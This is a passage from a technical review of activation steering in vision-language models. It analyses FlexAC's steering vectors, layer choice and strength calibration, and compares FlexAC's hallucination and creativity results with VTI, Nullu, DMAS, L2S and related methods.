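Both groups steered LLaVA-1.5-7B, so differences between models cannot explain their disagreement. Wu and colleagues give their chosen layer as 31 in the text and 30 in the results. Both numbers refer to the second-last layer if the text counts from 1 and the results from 0. Steering there reduced CHAIR-S from 54 to 30. Yuan and colleagues also reduced CHAIR-S substantially by steering layers 11 to 13, so a model can evidently have more than one useful place to intervene.

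In the late layers of LLaVA-1.5, though, results depend more on which layer is steered. When Wu and colleagues steered the last layer instead of the second-last, CHAIR-S was 51, the share of invented objects rose to 48% and MM-Vet fell to 12, from 36 without steering. Steering layer 27 made the model repeat itself endlessly, but steering layer 28 produced valid captions with a CHAIR-S of 33. Such jumps between neighbouring layers are hard to reconcile with the idea that grounding becomes steadily easier to control with depth. They may depend on how well a fixed steering strength suits each layer.

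Much of the disagreement probably comes from what each group was looking for. Yuan and colleagues wanted the layers where the angle between two answers is largest and where replacing a state has lasting effects. Wu and colleagues wanted the deepest layer where a difference remains. If a distinction appears around layer 12 and persists almost to the end, as in the LLaVA-1.5 plots, both searches can succeed on the same model and return layers far apart. Results from Qwen2.5-VL-7B also suggest that the search rule affects which layer is chosen. Wu and colleagues found that its factual and hallucinated states were already noticeably separate in shallower layers than LLaVA's, but their backward search still ended near the top.

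FlexAC's steering vector is the difference between a hallucinated and an ordinary answer, while REVIS's comes from comparing the same correct caption with and without the image. Late layers may suit REVIS's kind of vector better. *MAP* (2025) converted LLaVA-1.5's hidden states at every layer into word probabilities while the model described 3,000 images, and found that evidence for objects actually in the picture tended to converge after layer 24. A vector that strengthens visual evidence could act almost directly on the next word there, whereas a change at layer 12 still has to pass through 19 more layers.

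Token position probably contributes too. Wu and colleagues built their vector from the hidden state at the end-of-sequence token, after the model had processed a complete caption. The multiple-choice format that Yuan and colleagues followed uses the answer token instead, where the model has to retrieve information about one of two descriptions. *HALP* (2026) provides independent evidence that the best layer depends on the token. It trained classifiers to predict hallucinations from hidden states before the model had written anything. With tokens from the question, accuracy rose substantially with depth, and most models peaked in the second half of their layers. With visual tokens, accuracy changed little from layer to layer, and the best layer was halfway through FastVLM-7B and Phi4-VL but three-quarters of the way through Llama-3.2-11B-Vision.

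The effect of the example data is harder to judge. FlexAC's two descriptions come from separate runs of the model, so they can differ in length, style and level of detail as well as in their objects. Wu and colleagues' captions differ less, because GPT-3.5 created each hallucinated caption by editing a correct one. Neither study swapped the examples while keeping the vector, token and selection rule the same, so we can't tell how much of the disagreement over layers comes from the data.

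Measurements of attention show a different pattern across layers. *HIME* (2026) measured how sensitive each layer's attention was to hallucination in four models, and found the middle layers less sensitive than the early and late ones. In *HaloProbe* (2026), attention to the image in the first ten layers was about the same for real and invented objects, but in the last ten layers it was sometimes higher for invented ones. Both results are compatible with the steering experiments. A layer whose attention reacts little to hallucination can still be a good place to change the hidden state, because the change also affects every later layer.

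Researchers can choose a direction by its effect on the model's answers, without first settling which layer holds the difference between grounded and invented ones. In *Steering the Verifiability of Multimodal AI Hallucinations*, Pang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) computed a candidate direction for every combination of layer and token position after the instruction. They tried removing each from the hidden states and kept the one that reduced hallucination most while changing other behaviour least. They chose it on validation examples and tested it on separate ones, which avoids the selection problem in FlexAC's layer search. They removed the chosen direction at every layer, so the best layer for finding a direction need not be the only one at which to apply it.

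## Building a steering vector from hallucinated answers

Yuan and colleagues build FlexAC's steering vector once for each model. The vector is an average difference between hallucinated and ordinary descriptions, so it captures anything that consistently distinguishes the two, even if it is unrelated to association.

### Collecting the pairs

Yuan and colleagues collected pairs of descriptions as they had in their search for layers, this time from 2,000 randomly chosen MSCOCO photographs. To get the hallucinated description in each pair, they blurred the photograph and told the model to "include some hallucinated objects that are imagined but do not exist" and to treat them as real. Blurring makes the model rely more on what such scenes usually contain, and the instruction encourages it to add further imagined objects. The researchers report no test of either method alone.

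The multiple-choice prompt lists the two descriptions as options [1] and [2] and asks which is more appropriate. In the procedure of Panickssery and colleagues, the researchers fill in each answer in turn and record the hidden state at that answer, so the model's preference doesn't matter.

This format has an advantage over recording hidden states while the model writes each description, because those states would depend heavily on the particular words being written, and only one description would come with an instruction to invent. In the multiple-choice question, both answers follow the same request, which does not include that instruction.

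### Selecting and averaging

For each photograph, Yuan and colleagues subtract the grounded state from the hallucinated one. They keep the K pairs whose two states are furthest apart by cosine distance and average their differences:

v = (1/K) × Σ (hᵢᴴ − hᵢᴳ), over the K pairs with the largest 1 − cos(hᵢᴴ, hᵢᴳ)

Here hᵢᴴ and hᵢᴳ are the hallucinated and grounded states for photograph i at the layer to be steered. In the main experiments K is 50, so the final vector uses only 2.5% of the pairs.

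Averaging removes only what varies from pair to pair. Suppose two differences are (4, 3) and (4, −3), where the first number reflects association and the second reflects incidental details of the photograph. Their average is (4, 0), so the incidental details cancel out. If both differences were (4, 3), the average would keep the 3, even if it had nothing to do with association.

Yuan and colleagues tried eleven values of K, the number of pairs, between 1 and 2,000 on Qwen-VL. With very few pairs, results were fairly good but unstable. They settled near their best at about 50 pairs and became slightly worse with more, which the researchers attribute to noise from weaker examples. At every value, subtracting the vector (the faithful setting) and adding it (the creative setting) moved the scores to opposite sides of the unsteered model's score. The method therefore doesn't depend on an exact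 choice of K.

Selecting pairs may also matter less than its place in the method suggests. Yuan and colleagues tested a version without selection or the step that adjusts steering strength during generation. In the faithful setting, its CHAIR-S was 30.4%, compared with 19.2% for the full method and 40.6% without steering, so it achieved about half of the reduction. In the creative setting, it kept only about an eighth of the gain in VDAT, scoring 85.05 compared with 86.58 for the full method and 84.85 without steering. This test removed both steps together, so it can't separate their effects. But using all 2,000 pairs, which amounts to no selection, was only slightly worse than using 50, so most of the loss probably came from removing the strength adjustment.

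Results from text models give a rough idea of how many pairs a stable vector needs. In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun (2026) built vectors for 36 behaviours in the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 from random subsets of pairs, and compared each with a vector built from 500 pairs. For most behaviours, the cosine similarity exceeded 0.9 with 100 pairs and 0.95 with 150. FlexAC uses fewer pairs but selects them deliberately, so they may resemble one another more than a random sample would.

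It is uncertain whether they do, because cosine distance measures how far apart two states are, not the direction from one to the other. Two pairs can both have a large distance while their differences point in unrelated directions. Braun found that steering worked better for behaviours whose individual differences pointed in similar directions. These behaviours also tended to have larger differences, which gives FlexAC's rule some indirect support. Selecting pairs by how well their differences align with the average difference would be more direct.

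### Could the vector encode the option number?

Panickssery and colleagues found that in multiple-choice prompts, hidden states recorded at an answer letter can always be separated by letter, whatever the answer means. The same should apply to the option numbers "1" and "2". If the hallucinated description were always option 2, the steering vector would contain the difference between the two numbers as well as the difference between the descriptions.

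The usual remedy is to vary the order of the descriptions. Let b be the part of the difference due to the descriptions and t the part due to having "2" rather than "1". A pair with the hallucinated description second contributes b + t, and a pair with it first contributes b − t. With equal numbers of each, the average is b. Selecting pairs afterwards can make these numbers unequal. If 30 of the 50 selected pairs had one order and 20 the other, the average would be b + 0.2t or b − 0.2t, depending on which order was more common.

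Yuan and colleagues tested whether the order of the descriptions matters by plotting LLaVA-1.5's hidden states separately for each order. The hallucinated and grounded states formed distinct groups in the deeper layers in both plots, so the separation doesn't depend on which description comes first. But if every hallucinated description in a plot has the same option number, the number alone could separate the groups, and both plots would be equally clear even if the descriptions had no influence.

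Comparing the vectors from the two orders would be more informative. If b and t are at right angles, the cosine between b + t and b − t is

(|b|² − |t|²) / (|b|² + |t|²)

This is close to 1 when the descriptions dominate and close to −1 when the option numbers do. Yuan and colleagues do not report this comparison.

Some evidence suggests that the vector does not mainly encode the option number. The two groups overlap at layer 0, where states recorded at two different number tokens should already be easy to tell apart. The researchers may have recorded a different token, or mixed the option orders within each plot. The released files of *Flexible-Association-Control* include one named "option_sorts", which suggests that they kept track of the order. The vector also changes ordinary captions in the expected direction, which would be unlikely if it encoded only "2 rather than 1", since those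 captions contain no option numbers.

Balancing the answer order does not remove every effect of the format. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, randomised the answer positions for 40 sets of questions and steered two text models. The models were still easier to steer towards the intended answer when it had a particular letter or wording, and the favoured letter differed between sets. For several sets, steering moved almost half of the answers in the wrong direction. These tests used multiple-choice questions, so the letter bias may matter less for captions. The wide variation between inputs is a greater concern for FlexAC because its main results are averages over hundreds of images.

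### Accidental errors and deliberate invention

The instruction to invent objects is absent when the researchers record the hidden states, so it cannot affect the vector directly. However, it did shape the hallucinated descriptions. A model told to make things up may write differently from one that makes a mistake, so the vector could represent deliberate invention rather than the tendency behind accidental errors.

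Whether the vector represents deliberate invention or accidental error matters a great deal for Yuan and colleagues' hypothesis that hallucination and creativity share a mechanism, though it hardly matters to someone who only wants livelier stories. If the vector represents deliberate invention, we would expect adding it to help with creative tasks, and the result would reveal little about ordinary hallucination. But subtracting the vector reduces invented objects in captions where nobody asked for any, so it must have some connection with accidental errors, even if it also contains a response to the instruction.

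A cleaner test would build the vector from pairs of answers to the same request about the same unblurred image, where one answer in each pair happens to contain an invented object. Any creative gain from that vector would be much stronger evidence that hallucination and creativity share a mechanism.

Good results alone don't show what a vector represents. Braun built vectors for the same behaviours from seven types of prompt, which differed in whether they included instructions, worked examples or a filled-in answer. The vectors pointed in noticeably different directions but performed about equally well, so a vector can evidently be useful even when much of it reflects how the researchers wrote the prompts.

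### Task-specific vectors from GPT-4o

One general direction may not suit every creative task, since writing a metaphor and planning an event call for different kinds of association. Yuan and colleagues therefore build additional vectors from a few highly associative examples of the target task. They found that ordinary vision-language models struggle to produce such examples, so they use GPT-4o to write them. They then run the examples through the model being steered and compute the task-specific vector from its hidden states. During generation, they can add both the general and task-specific vectors, each with its own strength.

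Yuan and colleagues justify combining the two vectors by citing theoretical work showing that changes to a model's weights for different tasks can be added together. FlexAC adds directions to hidden states rather than changing weights, so that work makes the approach plausible but does not establish that the two vectors act independently. If they point partly in the same direction, adding both would push the model further that way than either vector's strength suggests.

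Using GPT-4o's texts also makes it harder to claim that the creativity is the steered model's own. GPT-4o isn't used during generation, and the vector is built from the steered model's hidden states, so it can only strengthen patterns that model already represents. But GPT-4o's texts determine which patterns are strengthened, and these may include GPT-4o's habits of tone, layout and length as well as its associations. The general vector doesn't have this problem, because the steered model wrote both sides of every pair.

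GPT-4o is also the judge in Creation-MMBench. If a task-specific vector makes answers resemble GPT-4o's writing, the judge may prefer them for that reason, which would raise the reward without any gain in originality. Scoring the same answers with a judge model from another developer, or with human raters, would help rule this out.

It is hard to tell how much the task-specific vectors contribute. Yuan and colleagues report that "FlexAC-DI", where DI stands for directional integration, slightly improved VDAT scores, and they cite this as evidence that the task-specific vectors matter. But elsewhere in the same comparison, a hyphen marks a removed component, which would mean that scores improved without those vectors. Other researchers cannot easily check, because the files listed for release include the general vector but no task-specific ones. A preliminary experiment on LLaVA-1.5 provides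 better evidence for the shared-mechanism hypothesis. It used only the difference between hallucinated and ordinary answers, and VDAT scores also rose as the steering strength increased.

### Other contrasts, other vectors

Other researchers have built steering vectors from different comparisons, mostly to reduce hallucination. Liu, Ye and colleagues (2024), in *Reducing Hallucinations in Vision-Language Models via Latent Space Steering*, introduced visual and textual intervention (VTI). To build its textual vector, they took 50 images with accurate captions and had a GPT model rewrite each caption to include hallucinations. They subtracted the last token's hidden state for the altered caption from that for the accurate one, then used principal component analysis to find the main direction of these differences. Because the altered caption is an edit of the accurate one, the two should differ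 less in style than FlexAC's separately written descriptions. However, a text model wrote the errors on request, so they are not errors the vision-language model made itself.

VTI's visual vector involves no captions. Liu and colleagues found that about 15% of the image encoder's features changed considerably when they added noise to a picture. Averaging the features over many noisy copies reduced hallucination, but processing all those copies for every request would be slow. They therefore estimated the effect of averaging in advance. For each example image, they masked random patches in several copies, averaged the encoder's hidden states over the copies, and subtracted the states for the original image:

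visual difference = average of h(masked copies) − h(original)

The visual vector is the main direction across the example images. It represents a more stable reading of a picture and doesn't represent what is true or false about it.

Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Nullu*, also compared accurate captions with versions altered by GPT-3.5, but they looked for several directions instead of one. They averaged the hidden states over all tokens of each caption, subtracted accurate from hallucinated, and extracted the k directions that accounted for most of the differences. Nullu then edits the model's weights so that the small networks in layers 16 to 32 can no longer write anything along those directions:

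W′ = (I − VVᵀ)W

W is the original weight matrix, the columns of V are the k directions, and I is the identity matrix, which by itself would leave W unchanged. If V contained only the direction (1, 0), outputs of (3, 4) and (−3, 4) would both become (0, 4). The edit needs no gradient-based training and adds no computing time during generation, but it changes the weights, so it isn't "training-free" as defined here.

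Removing two directions from LLaVA-1.5 barely changed CHAIR-S, which was 20.2% compared with 20.4% for the original model. Removing four reduced it to 15.2%, and removing eight or sixteen worked less well than four. This suggests that a single direction may not capture everything that separates these captions, although Yang and colleagues chose the number of directions by its CHAIR results. When they converted the directions into words, they got common ones such as "background" and "middle", which overlapped with the words LLaVA-1.5 tended to produce when given distorted images. Some of what Nullu removes therefore appears to be general language habit. *Mitigating Entangled Steering in Large Vision-Language Models for Hallucination Reduction* (2026) likewise reports that Nullu changes how often the model uses certain words and that VTI affects when it stops writing.

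A useful vector can also come from text alone. In *Textual Steering Vectors Can Improve Visual Understanding in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Gan, Fu and colleagues (2025) used the text-only language models on which several vision-language models were built. They wrote sentences containing words for a concept such as counting or spatial position. Their most successful method averaged the text model's hidden states at those words and subtracted the average for the other words in the same sentences. They then added the vector to the vision-language model's image tokens, text tokens or both.

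The vector for spatial relationships raised PaliGemma2-3B's accuracy on questions about where objects are from 76.0% to 83.3%, or about 11 more correct answers out of 150. In another demonstration, Gan and colleagues showed a larger PaliGemma2 model a plain yellow-orange image and added a vector for "red" to the image tokens. As they increased the vector's strength, the model's most likely answer changed from yellow-orange to orange and then to red. Vectors learned from text evidently keep much of their meaning after a model learns to process images. Gan and colleagues did not target hallucination or creativity, but their results make it plausible that a vector for imaginative writing could also come from text alone.

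The approach that needs the least data uses only one example. Shi, Yang and Liu (2026), in *One-shot Optimized Steering Vector for Hallucination Mitigation for VLMs*, had the model describe each candidate image several times and chose the image whose descriptions varied most in their CHAIR scores. This gave them a good and a bad caption, both written by the model without any instruction to invent. They started with a random vector and adjusted it by gradient descent to make the good caption more probable and the bad one less so. Another term kept the vector close to a reference point, which they computed by having an image generator draw the model's caption and comparing the drawing with the original picture.

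Choosing the example carefully mattered mainly for coverage. Without steering, LLaVA-1.5 had a CHAIR-S of 53.0% and coverage of 81.0%. Vectors from ten randomly chosen examples reduced CHAIR-S to 24.6% on average, but coverage fell to 67.4%. With the selected example, CHAIR-S was 25.8% and coverage was 77.6%. Shi and colleagues leave the model's weights unchanged and train no auxiliary network, so their method counts as training-free under the definition used here. It still differs substantially from FlexAC, because they optimise 4,096 numbers while FlexAC only averages. Their pair of captions is close to the cleaner contrast needed to test FlexAC's hypothesis, but they used the vector only to reduce hallucination and improve safety, not for creative tasks.

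These methods also differ in what a positive steering strength does:

| Method | Contrast | Where it acts | Effect of adding the vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| FlexAC | Answers with invented objects minus ordinary answers | Three middle layers | More association |
| VTI, textual | Accurate captions minus altered captions | All layers of the language model | More grounding |
| VTI, visual | Average of masked copies minus original image | All layers of the image encoder | More grounding |
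| Nullu | Altered captions minus accurate captions | Weights in layers 16–32 | None, since it removes directions |
| Text-derived | Concept words minus other words | Image tokens, text tokens or both | More emphasis on the concept |
| One example | Good caption against bad caption, by optimisation | Image tokens at a chosen layer | More grounding |

Subtracting VTI's textual vector should therefore push a model in roughly the same direction as adding FlexAC's. Liu and colleagues tried only positive strengths, from 0.1 to 1.0, so they did not test whether subtracting the vector would help with creative work. Nullu cannot be reversed this way, because a direction and its opposite define the same edit.

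## Adding, subtracting and scaling the vector during generation

FlexAC uses the same general steering vector for every image and request. A setting chosen before generation determines the direction of steering, and the hidden state about to be changed determines its strength. Other methods choose a different vector for each request.

### The three steps

At each steered layer, Yuan and colleagues first set the steering strength from the angle between the hidden state h and the steering vector v:

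α = sigmoid(max(−cos(h, v), 0))

The sigmoid function, 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ), converts any number x to a value between 0 and 1. The steering strength is higher when h points away from v and lowest when h already points at least partly along v. This is meant to avoid over-steering, where pushing an already imaginative answer further makes it irrelevant or changes its style.

The software then adds the general vector v₁ and, if the task has one, the task-specific vector v₂:

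h′ = h + α₁v₁ + α₂v₂

Finally, it scales the result back to the original length, so that only the direction of the hidden state has changed:

h″ = h′ × |h| / |h′|

Suppose that h is (3, 4), which has a length of 5, that v is (2, −1), and that there is no task-specific vector. The cosine between h and v is 0.18. To subtract the vector, we can treat −v as the direction of the push and measure the alignment with −v instead:

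| | Adding v | Subtracting v |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine with the direction of the push | 0.18 | −0.18 |
| Strength | 0.5 | 0.545 |
| State after the push | (4, 3.5) | (1.91, 4.54) |
| State after restoring the length | (3.76, 3.29) | (1.94, 4.61) |
| Change in direction | 12° towards v | 14° away from v |

FlexAC repeats these steps at three neighbouring layers, each with its own vector. Each layer adds its update to the state it receives, so the first vector is still present when the second is added. If the three vectors are similar, adding each at a strength of 0.5 shifts the state by roughly 1.5 times one vector.

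### How much the strength can vary

The calibration rule changes the steering strength much less than its purpose suggests. The sigmoid's input is always between 0 and 1, so the strength is always between 0.5 and 0.73. The strongest push is therefore less than 1.5 times the weakest, and the steering never switches off. A hidden state that points exactly along v gets the same strength, 0.5, as one at right angles to it. Without the sigmoid, the strength would range from 0 to 1, and aligned states would get no push. REVIS, by comparison, has a gate that can switch its steering off.

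In practice the range is probably narrower still. Two unrelated directions in a space of thousands of dimensions are almost at right angles, so most cosines may be close to zero. A cosine of −0.1 gives a strength of 0.525, and −0.3 gives only 0.57. If typical values are this small, FlexAC works much like always adding half the vector and then restoring the length.

Restoring the length does some of the work intended for the calibration rule. If θ is the angle between h and v, adding αv and rescaling turns the state by

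arctan(α|v| sin θ / (|h| + α|v| cos θ))

With the lengths in the example and a strength of 0.5, a state at right angles to v turns by 12.6°, one at 30° to v turns by 5.4°, and one that already points along v doesn't turn at all. States that are already well aligned with v therefore turn less at the same strength.

The printed rule is also ambiguous about subtraction. Yuan and colleagues give α as −1 for the faithful setting and 1 for the creative one, but the rule produces only positive numbers between 0.5 and 0.73. Presumably the −1 or 1 sets the direction and the rule sets the amount. (One passage in the paper gives 1 for the faithful setting as well, which looks like a slip, since the description of the experiments and the documentation of *Flexible-Association-Control* both give −1.)

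The software could then measure alignment with v and reverse the push afterwards, or measure alignment with −v, as in the example. The first method pushes hardest on states that already point away from association and most gently on those that need the most correction. The second avoids this problem. The formula in the paper contains only v, and the documentation explains which value to set but not how the calculation uses it. The choice makes little difference in the example, where the first method gives a final state of (2.03, 4.57) instead of (1.94, 4.61). The narrow range of strengths limits both the harm from a wrong sign and the benefit from a right one.

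### Varying the strength by hand

Before adding calibration, Yuan and colleagues tested the plain rule, h′ = h + αv, on LLaVA-1.5 with α from −1.5 to 1.5. Over that range, CHAIR rose from about 38.8 to 53.6 and VDAT from about 83 to 87.9. Adjusting α alone can therefore move the model gradually in either direction. Yuan and colleagues do not say which version of CHAIR they used, but the values fit CHAIR-S.

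However, subtracting the vector has a larger effect than adding it. If the unsteered model scored the same here as in the main experiments, subtracting one and a half times the vector lowered CHAIR by 12 points and VDAT by almost 4, while adding the same amount raised CHAIR by only about 3 points and VDAT by about 1. The unsteered model may already be close to the most associative behaviour that this vector can produce, or VDAT may have little room to rise.

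The sweep doesn't show where steering starts to damage the model, because Yuan and colleagues report only these two scores and stop at 1.5. Results from a different method give some idea of what happens at higher strengths. In *Dynamic Multimodal Activation Steering for Hallucination Mitigation in Large Vision-Language Models*, Yin, Chen and colleagues (2026) varied the strength of two vectors that push towards grounding and measured F1 on POPE-style questions with Qwen-VL. Negative strengths lowered F1 and moderate positive ones raised it, but very large positive ones made it collapse.

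### What calibration and pair selection add

On Qwen-VL, FlexAC without pair selection or calibration reduced CHAIR-S by only about half as much as the full method. Pair selection made little difference, so calibration seems to account for most of the remaining reduction, which is puzzling given how little the steering strength can vary.

The result is even harder to explain if the simpler version used a constant strength of 1, the value Yuan and colleagues give for their experiments. Calibration would then have weakened each push yet doubled its effect. The LLaVA-1.5 results fit the same pattern, with the full method reaching a CHAIR-S of 36.6%, lower than the plain rule achieved at −1.5.

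Restoring the length may explain part of the difference, if the researchers removed that step along with calibration. LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen-VL normalise the hidden state before each layer computes its update, but they add the update to the state at its original length. The same update therefore changes the direction of a long state less than that of a short one, so steering that changes the length also changes how much influence the later layers have. This effect may be too small to account for the difference. The simpler version may also have used a different strength, or the released code may calculate the strength differently from the printed formula. Testing a version with a constant strength of 0.5 and the length restored would show whether calibration itself has an effect, but Yuan and colleagues do not report such a test.

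### The cost in time

Steering adds very little computation. A model with 7 billion weights performs roughly 7 billion multiplications for each new token. FlexAC adds well under 100,000 operations, a few on each of about 4,000 numbers at three layers. Yuan and colleagues timed Qwen-VL on the full CHAIR test and found that steering increased the running time only minimally. VCD was much slower because it runs the model twice for every token.

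Running time also depends on how much the model writes, and Qwen-VL's captions are about a fifth shorter in the faithful setting. If they timed that setting, the shorter captions would hide some of the extra time. Yin, Chen and colleagues avoided this problem by fixing answer length at 64, 128 and 256 tokens. In their test on LLaVA-1.5, VCD took almost twice as long as the unsteered model, while their own steering method added little time.

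### Choosing the vector by the meaning of the question

FlexAC's calibration changes the strength of the steering but not its direction. VTI likewise adds the same vectors for every request. Yin, Chen and colleagues argue that one direction cannot suit every question, because the difference between a true and a false answer depends on what the question is about. Their method, dynamic multimodal activation steering (DMAS), stores several vectors and retrieves one for each request.

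They started with questions from AMBER and SEED, another benchmark for vision-language models, and sorted them into four clusters by meaning. For each question, they ran the model once with the right answer and once with a wrong one, and recorded the outputs of its attention heads, the parallel parts into which each layer divides its attention. The smaller LLaVA-1.5 has 1,024 of these heads. The average difference between the two runs within a cluster, after principal component analysis to reduce noise, became that cluster's "truthfulness" vector.

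When a request arrives, a separate text model converts it into an embedding. The software compares this with the average embedding of each cluster and retrieves the vector of the closest one. It also uses a "visual perception" vector, which comes from comparing a clean image and a correct list of objects with a noisy image and an incorrect list. For each vector, it changes only the K heads with the largest differences:

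steered head output = head output + αt + βp

Here t and p are the head's parts of the truthfulness vector and the visual perception vector. If a head is not among the K selected for one of the vectors, the software leaves out that vector's term. The researchers chose α, β and K by grid search, trying many combinations and keeping the best.

DMAS reduced LLaVA-1.5's CHAIR-S from 51.0% to 30.8%. The truthfulness vector alone reduced it to 34.2%, and the visual perception vector alone reduced it to 42.4%. The gains were smaller on two newer models, about 4 points on Qwen2.5-VL and 2 points on InternVL3.

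The CHAIR results provide little evidence about whether choosing a vector for each request helps, though. DMAS selects the vector from the text of the request alone, and a captioning test normally gives the same instruction with every photograph. DMAS would then use the same vector every time, as a fixed method does.

Better evidence comes from MME, a benchmark whose yes-or-no questions cover the existence, number, position and colour of objects. Retrieving a vector for each question beat combining all the truthfulness vectors into one, in all four categories on both models tested. On Qwen-VL's position questions, the combined vector did worse than no steering. The variety of the stored examples also matters. When Yin, Chen and colleagues built the vectors from POPE, which asks only whether objects are present, LLaVA-1.5's colour score fell from 173 to 153 out of 200.

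### Choosing the vector by the model's own state

Two requests with similar wording can put a model in quite different internal states. *IDEEA*, by Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), therefore chooses a direction based on the model's activations instead of the request's wording. They tested it only on text models, mainly with TruthfulQA.

For each selected attention head, IDEEA groups the activations for truthful and untruthful answers separately, into two to six clusters each. It then pairs each untruthful cluster with a truthful one, choosing the pairing whose directions agree best. During generation, one version of IDEEA picks the direction of the cluster nearest to the current activation. The other, called min-perp, picks the direction most closely aligned with that activation, to preserve as much of its original meaning as possible.

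Wang, Li and colleagues multiply the share of truthful answers by the share of informative ones, so that a model can't score well by refusing to answer. Across six models, min-perp raised this product by 34.2% on average. The best competing method, spectral editing of activations (SEA), which applies the same edit to every input, raised it by 17.4%.

Much of that lead comes from the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2, where min-perp doubled the product from 0.28 to 0.57 and SEA lowered it slightly. Over the other five models, the average gains were about 20% for min-perp and 21% for SEA. Choosing a direction for each input seems to make steering more reliable across models, but a good fixed method can do just as well on most of them.

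The researchers also argue that a fixed direction can push a model into safe but useless replies such as "I have no comment". On the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, inference-time intervention raised the share of uninformative answers from 37% to 45%, while min-perp reduced it to 15%. Outright refusals cannot explain the increase, because they fell from 37% to 31% under inference-time intervention. Contrastive activation addition also uses one fixed direction but reduced uninformative answers to 17%, so a fixed direction does not always cause the problem.

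Letting each activation combine any untruthful cluster with any truthful one produced worse results on all six models than the nearest-cluster version, which used a smaller set of consistent directions.

### Predicting a vector with a trained network

Parekh and colleagues compute a new vector for each input instead of choosing from a stored set. If the right answer to a question is known, one can append it to the question, append a wrong answer to a second copy of the question, and subtract the model's hidden state for one version from its hidden state for the other. The resulting vector is specific to that question, but steering is unnecessary when the answer is already known.

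They therefore train a small two-layer network to predict this vector from the hidden state at the end of the question. Their method, Learn-to-Steer (L2S), adds the prediction to every token of the answer at one layer. The extra network means that L2S is not training-free. For the hallucination tests, they trained it on 70% of the POPE questions and tested it on another 20%. LLaVA-1.5's accuracy was as follows:

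| POPE variant | No steering | One averaged vector | L2S | Vector from the known answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 84.1% | 83.5% | 87.7% | 89.9% |
| Popular | 80.2% | 78.4% | 83.8% | 88.3% |
| Adversarial | 77.0% | 76.2% | 79.2% | 83.4% |

The averaged vector made the model worse on all three variants, and on two of them it did worse than a random vector of the same length. Parekh and colleagues suggest that the differences vary too much between questions for an average to be useful. POPE's format may add to the problem. Half of its answers are "yes" and half are "no", so half of the differences may point from "no" towards "yes" and the rest the opposite way. Averaging them would then cancel much of the signal.

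This failure does not carry over directly to FlexAC. Yuan and colleagues always subtract the ordinary description from the one with more invented objects, so their differences have a consistent meaning that an average can preserve. A fixed vector works better when the examples share a direction, and captions may suit it better than yes-or-no questions.

L2S improved captions much less. It reduced CHAIR-S from 52.8% to 51.8% and CHAIR-I from 17.3% to 16.1%, assuming the paper swapped the two column labels, as the sizes of the numbers suggest. Coverage rose from 71.2% to 73.5% and length barely changed, so the small improvement did not come from shorter or less complete captions.

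### Who decides which way to steer

FlexAC users choose whether to add or subtract the vector. According to the documentation of *Flexible-Association-Control*, they set a control factor to −1 for factual work or 1 for creative work before starting the program. Yuan and colleagues made this choice for each benchmark, subtracting the vector for CHAIR and POPE and adding it for VDAT and Creation-MMBench. They describe FlexAC as allowing "task-aware switching", but the method does not detect the type of task from the request, and calibration adjusts the strength only after the user has chosen the direction.

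This is enough for a program with one purpose, such as captioning photographs for blind readers. A general assistant receives both factual and creative requests, so it would need a user setting or software that classifies each request. DMAS uses the text of a request to choose between stored vectors, and the same approach could choose between adding and subtracting one. Parekh and colleagues mention CAST, a related method for text models that scales a fixed vector according to how closely the input matches a separate "condition" vector. But DMAS and L2S were built to reduce hallucination or make answers safer, and neither paper tests switching between factual and creative requests.

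Some requests also need both settings. A travel journal based on a photograph should describe the place accurately and invent the traveller's thoughts. FlexAC's control factor applies to the whole answer, so the user has to choose one direction for both parts.

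## How far hallucination falls when the vector is subtracted

Yuan and colleagues tested FlexAC's faithful setting, which subtracts the vector, on three models. They used CHAIR to score descriptions of 500 photographs, and all three models mentioned fewer objects that weren't there. But on POPE's yes-or-no questions about whether an object is present, two of the three answered yes more often, including when the object was absent.

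### Fewer invented objects in captions

| Model | Method | CHAIR-S | CHAIR-I | Coverage | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-VL | None | 40.6 | 12.5 | 71.7 | 94.6 |
| | FlexAC | 19.2 | 5.4 | 62.5 | 74.8 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | None | 50.8 | 14.3 | 79.7 | 97.3 |
| | HA-DPO | 36.8 | 10.4 | 74.0 | 88.3 |
| | FlexAC | 36.6 | 10.4 | 75.0 | 95.1 |
| DeepSeek-VL2-tiny | None | 32.6 | 9.2 | 67.0 | 121.0 |
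| | FlexAC | 28.6 | 8.1 | 64.7 | 117.0 |

Subtracting the vector reduced the number of captions with an invented object, out of 500, from 203 to 96 on Qwen-VL, from 254 to 183 on LLaVA-1.5 and from 163 to 143 on DeepSeek-VL2-tiny. The last difference, 4 percentage points, could be due to chance, since its standard error would be about 2.9 points if the two sets of captions were independent samples. Comparing the captions photograph by photograph would be more precise, but Yuan and colleagues report only totals.

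On LLaVA-1.5, FlexAC matched HA-DPO, even though HA-DPO retrains the model. The two differed by one caption on CHAIR-S and were equal on CHAIR-I, and FlexAC kept slightly more coverage. VCD and VAF did not lower CHAIR-S by more than 3 points on any model.

Yuan and colleagues report a 29% reduction in hallucination on CHAIR in their abstract, but none of their results produces that number. CHAIR-S fell by 53% on Qwen-VL, 28% on LLaVA-1.5 and 12% on the third model, an average of 31%. CHAIR-I fell by 57%, 27% and 12% on the same models. The closest match is the 28.0% reduction in CHAIR-S on LLaVA-1.5. If 29% was meant as the best result, it greatly understates the reduction on Qwen-VL.

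### How much comes from saying less

Coverage fell on every model, so part of the improvement came at the expense of objects that really were in the photographs. From coverage and CHAIR-I, we can estimate how many invented objects a model mentions for every 100 listed objects in the photographs:

invented objects = coverage × CHAIR-I / (100 − CHAIR-I)

| Model | Real objects mentioned | Invented objects mentioned |
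|---|---|---|
| Qwen-VL | 71.7 → 62.5 | 10.2 → 3.6 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 79.7 → 75.0 | 13.3 → 8.7 |
| DeepSeek-VL2-tiny | 67.0 → 64.7 | 6.8 → 5.7 |

These estimates are rough because CHAIR-I counts repeated mentions of an object and coverage does not. Subtraction appears to be selective, since Qwen-VL dropped about 65% of its invented objects but only 13% of its real ones. But real objects are far more common, so each model still lost at least as many real objects as invented ones.

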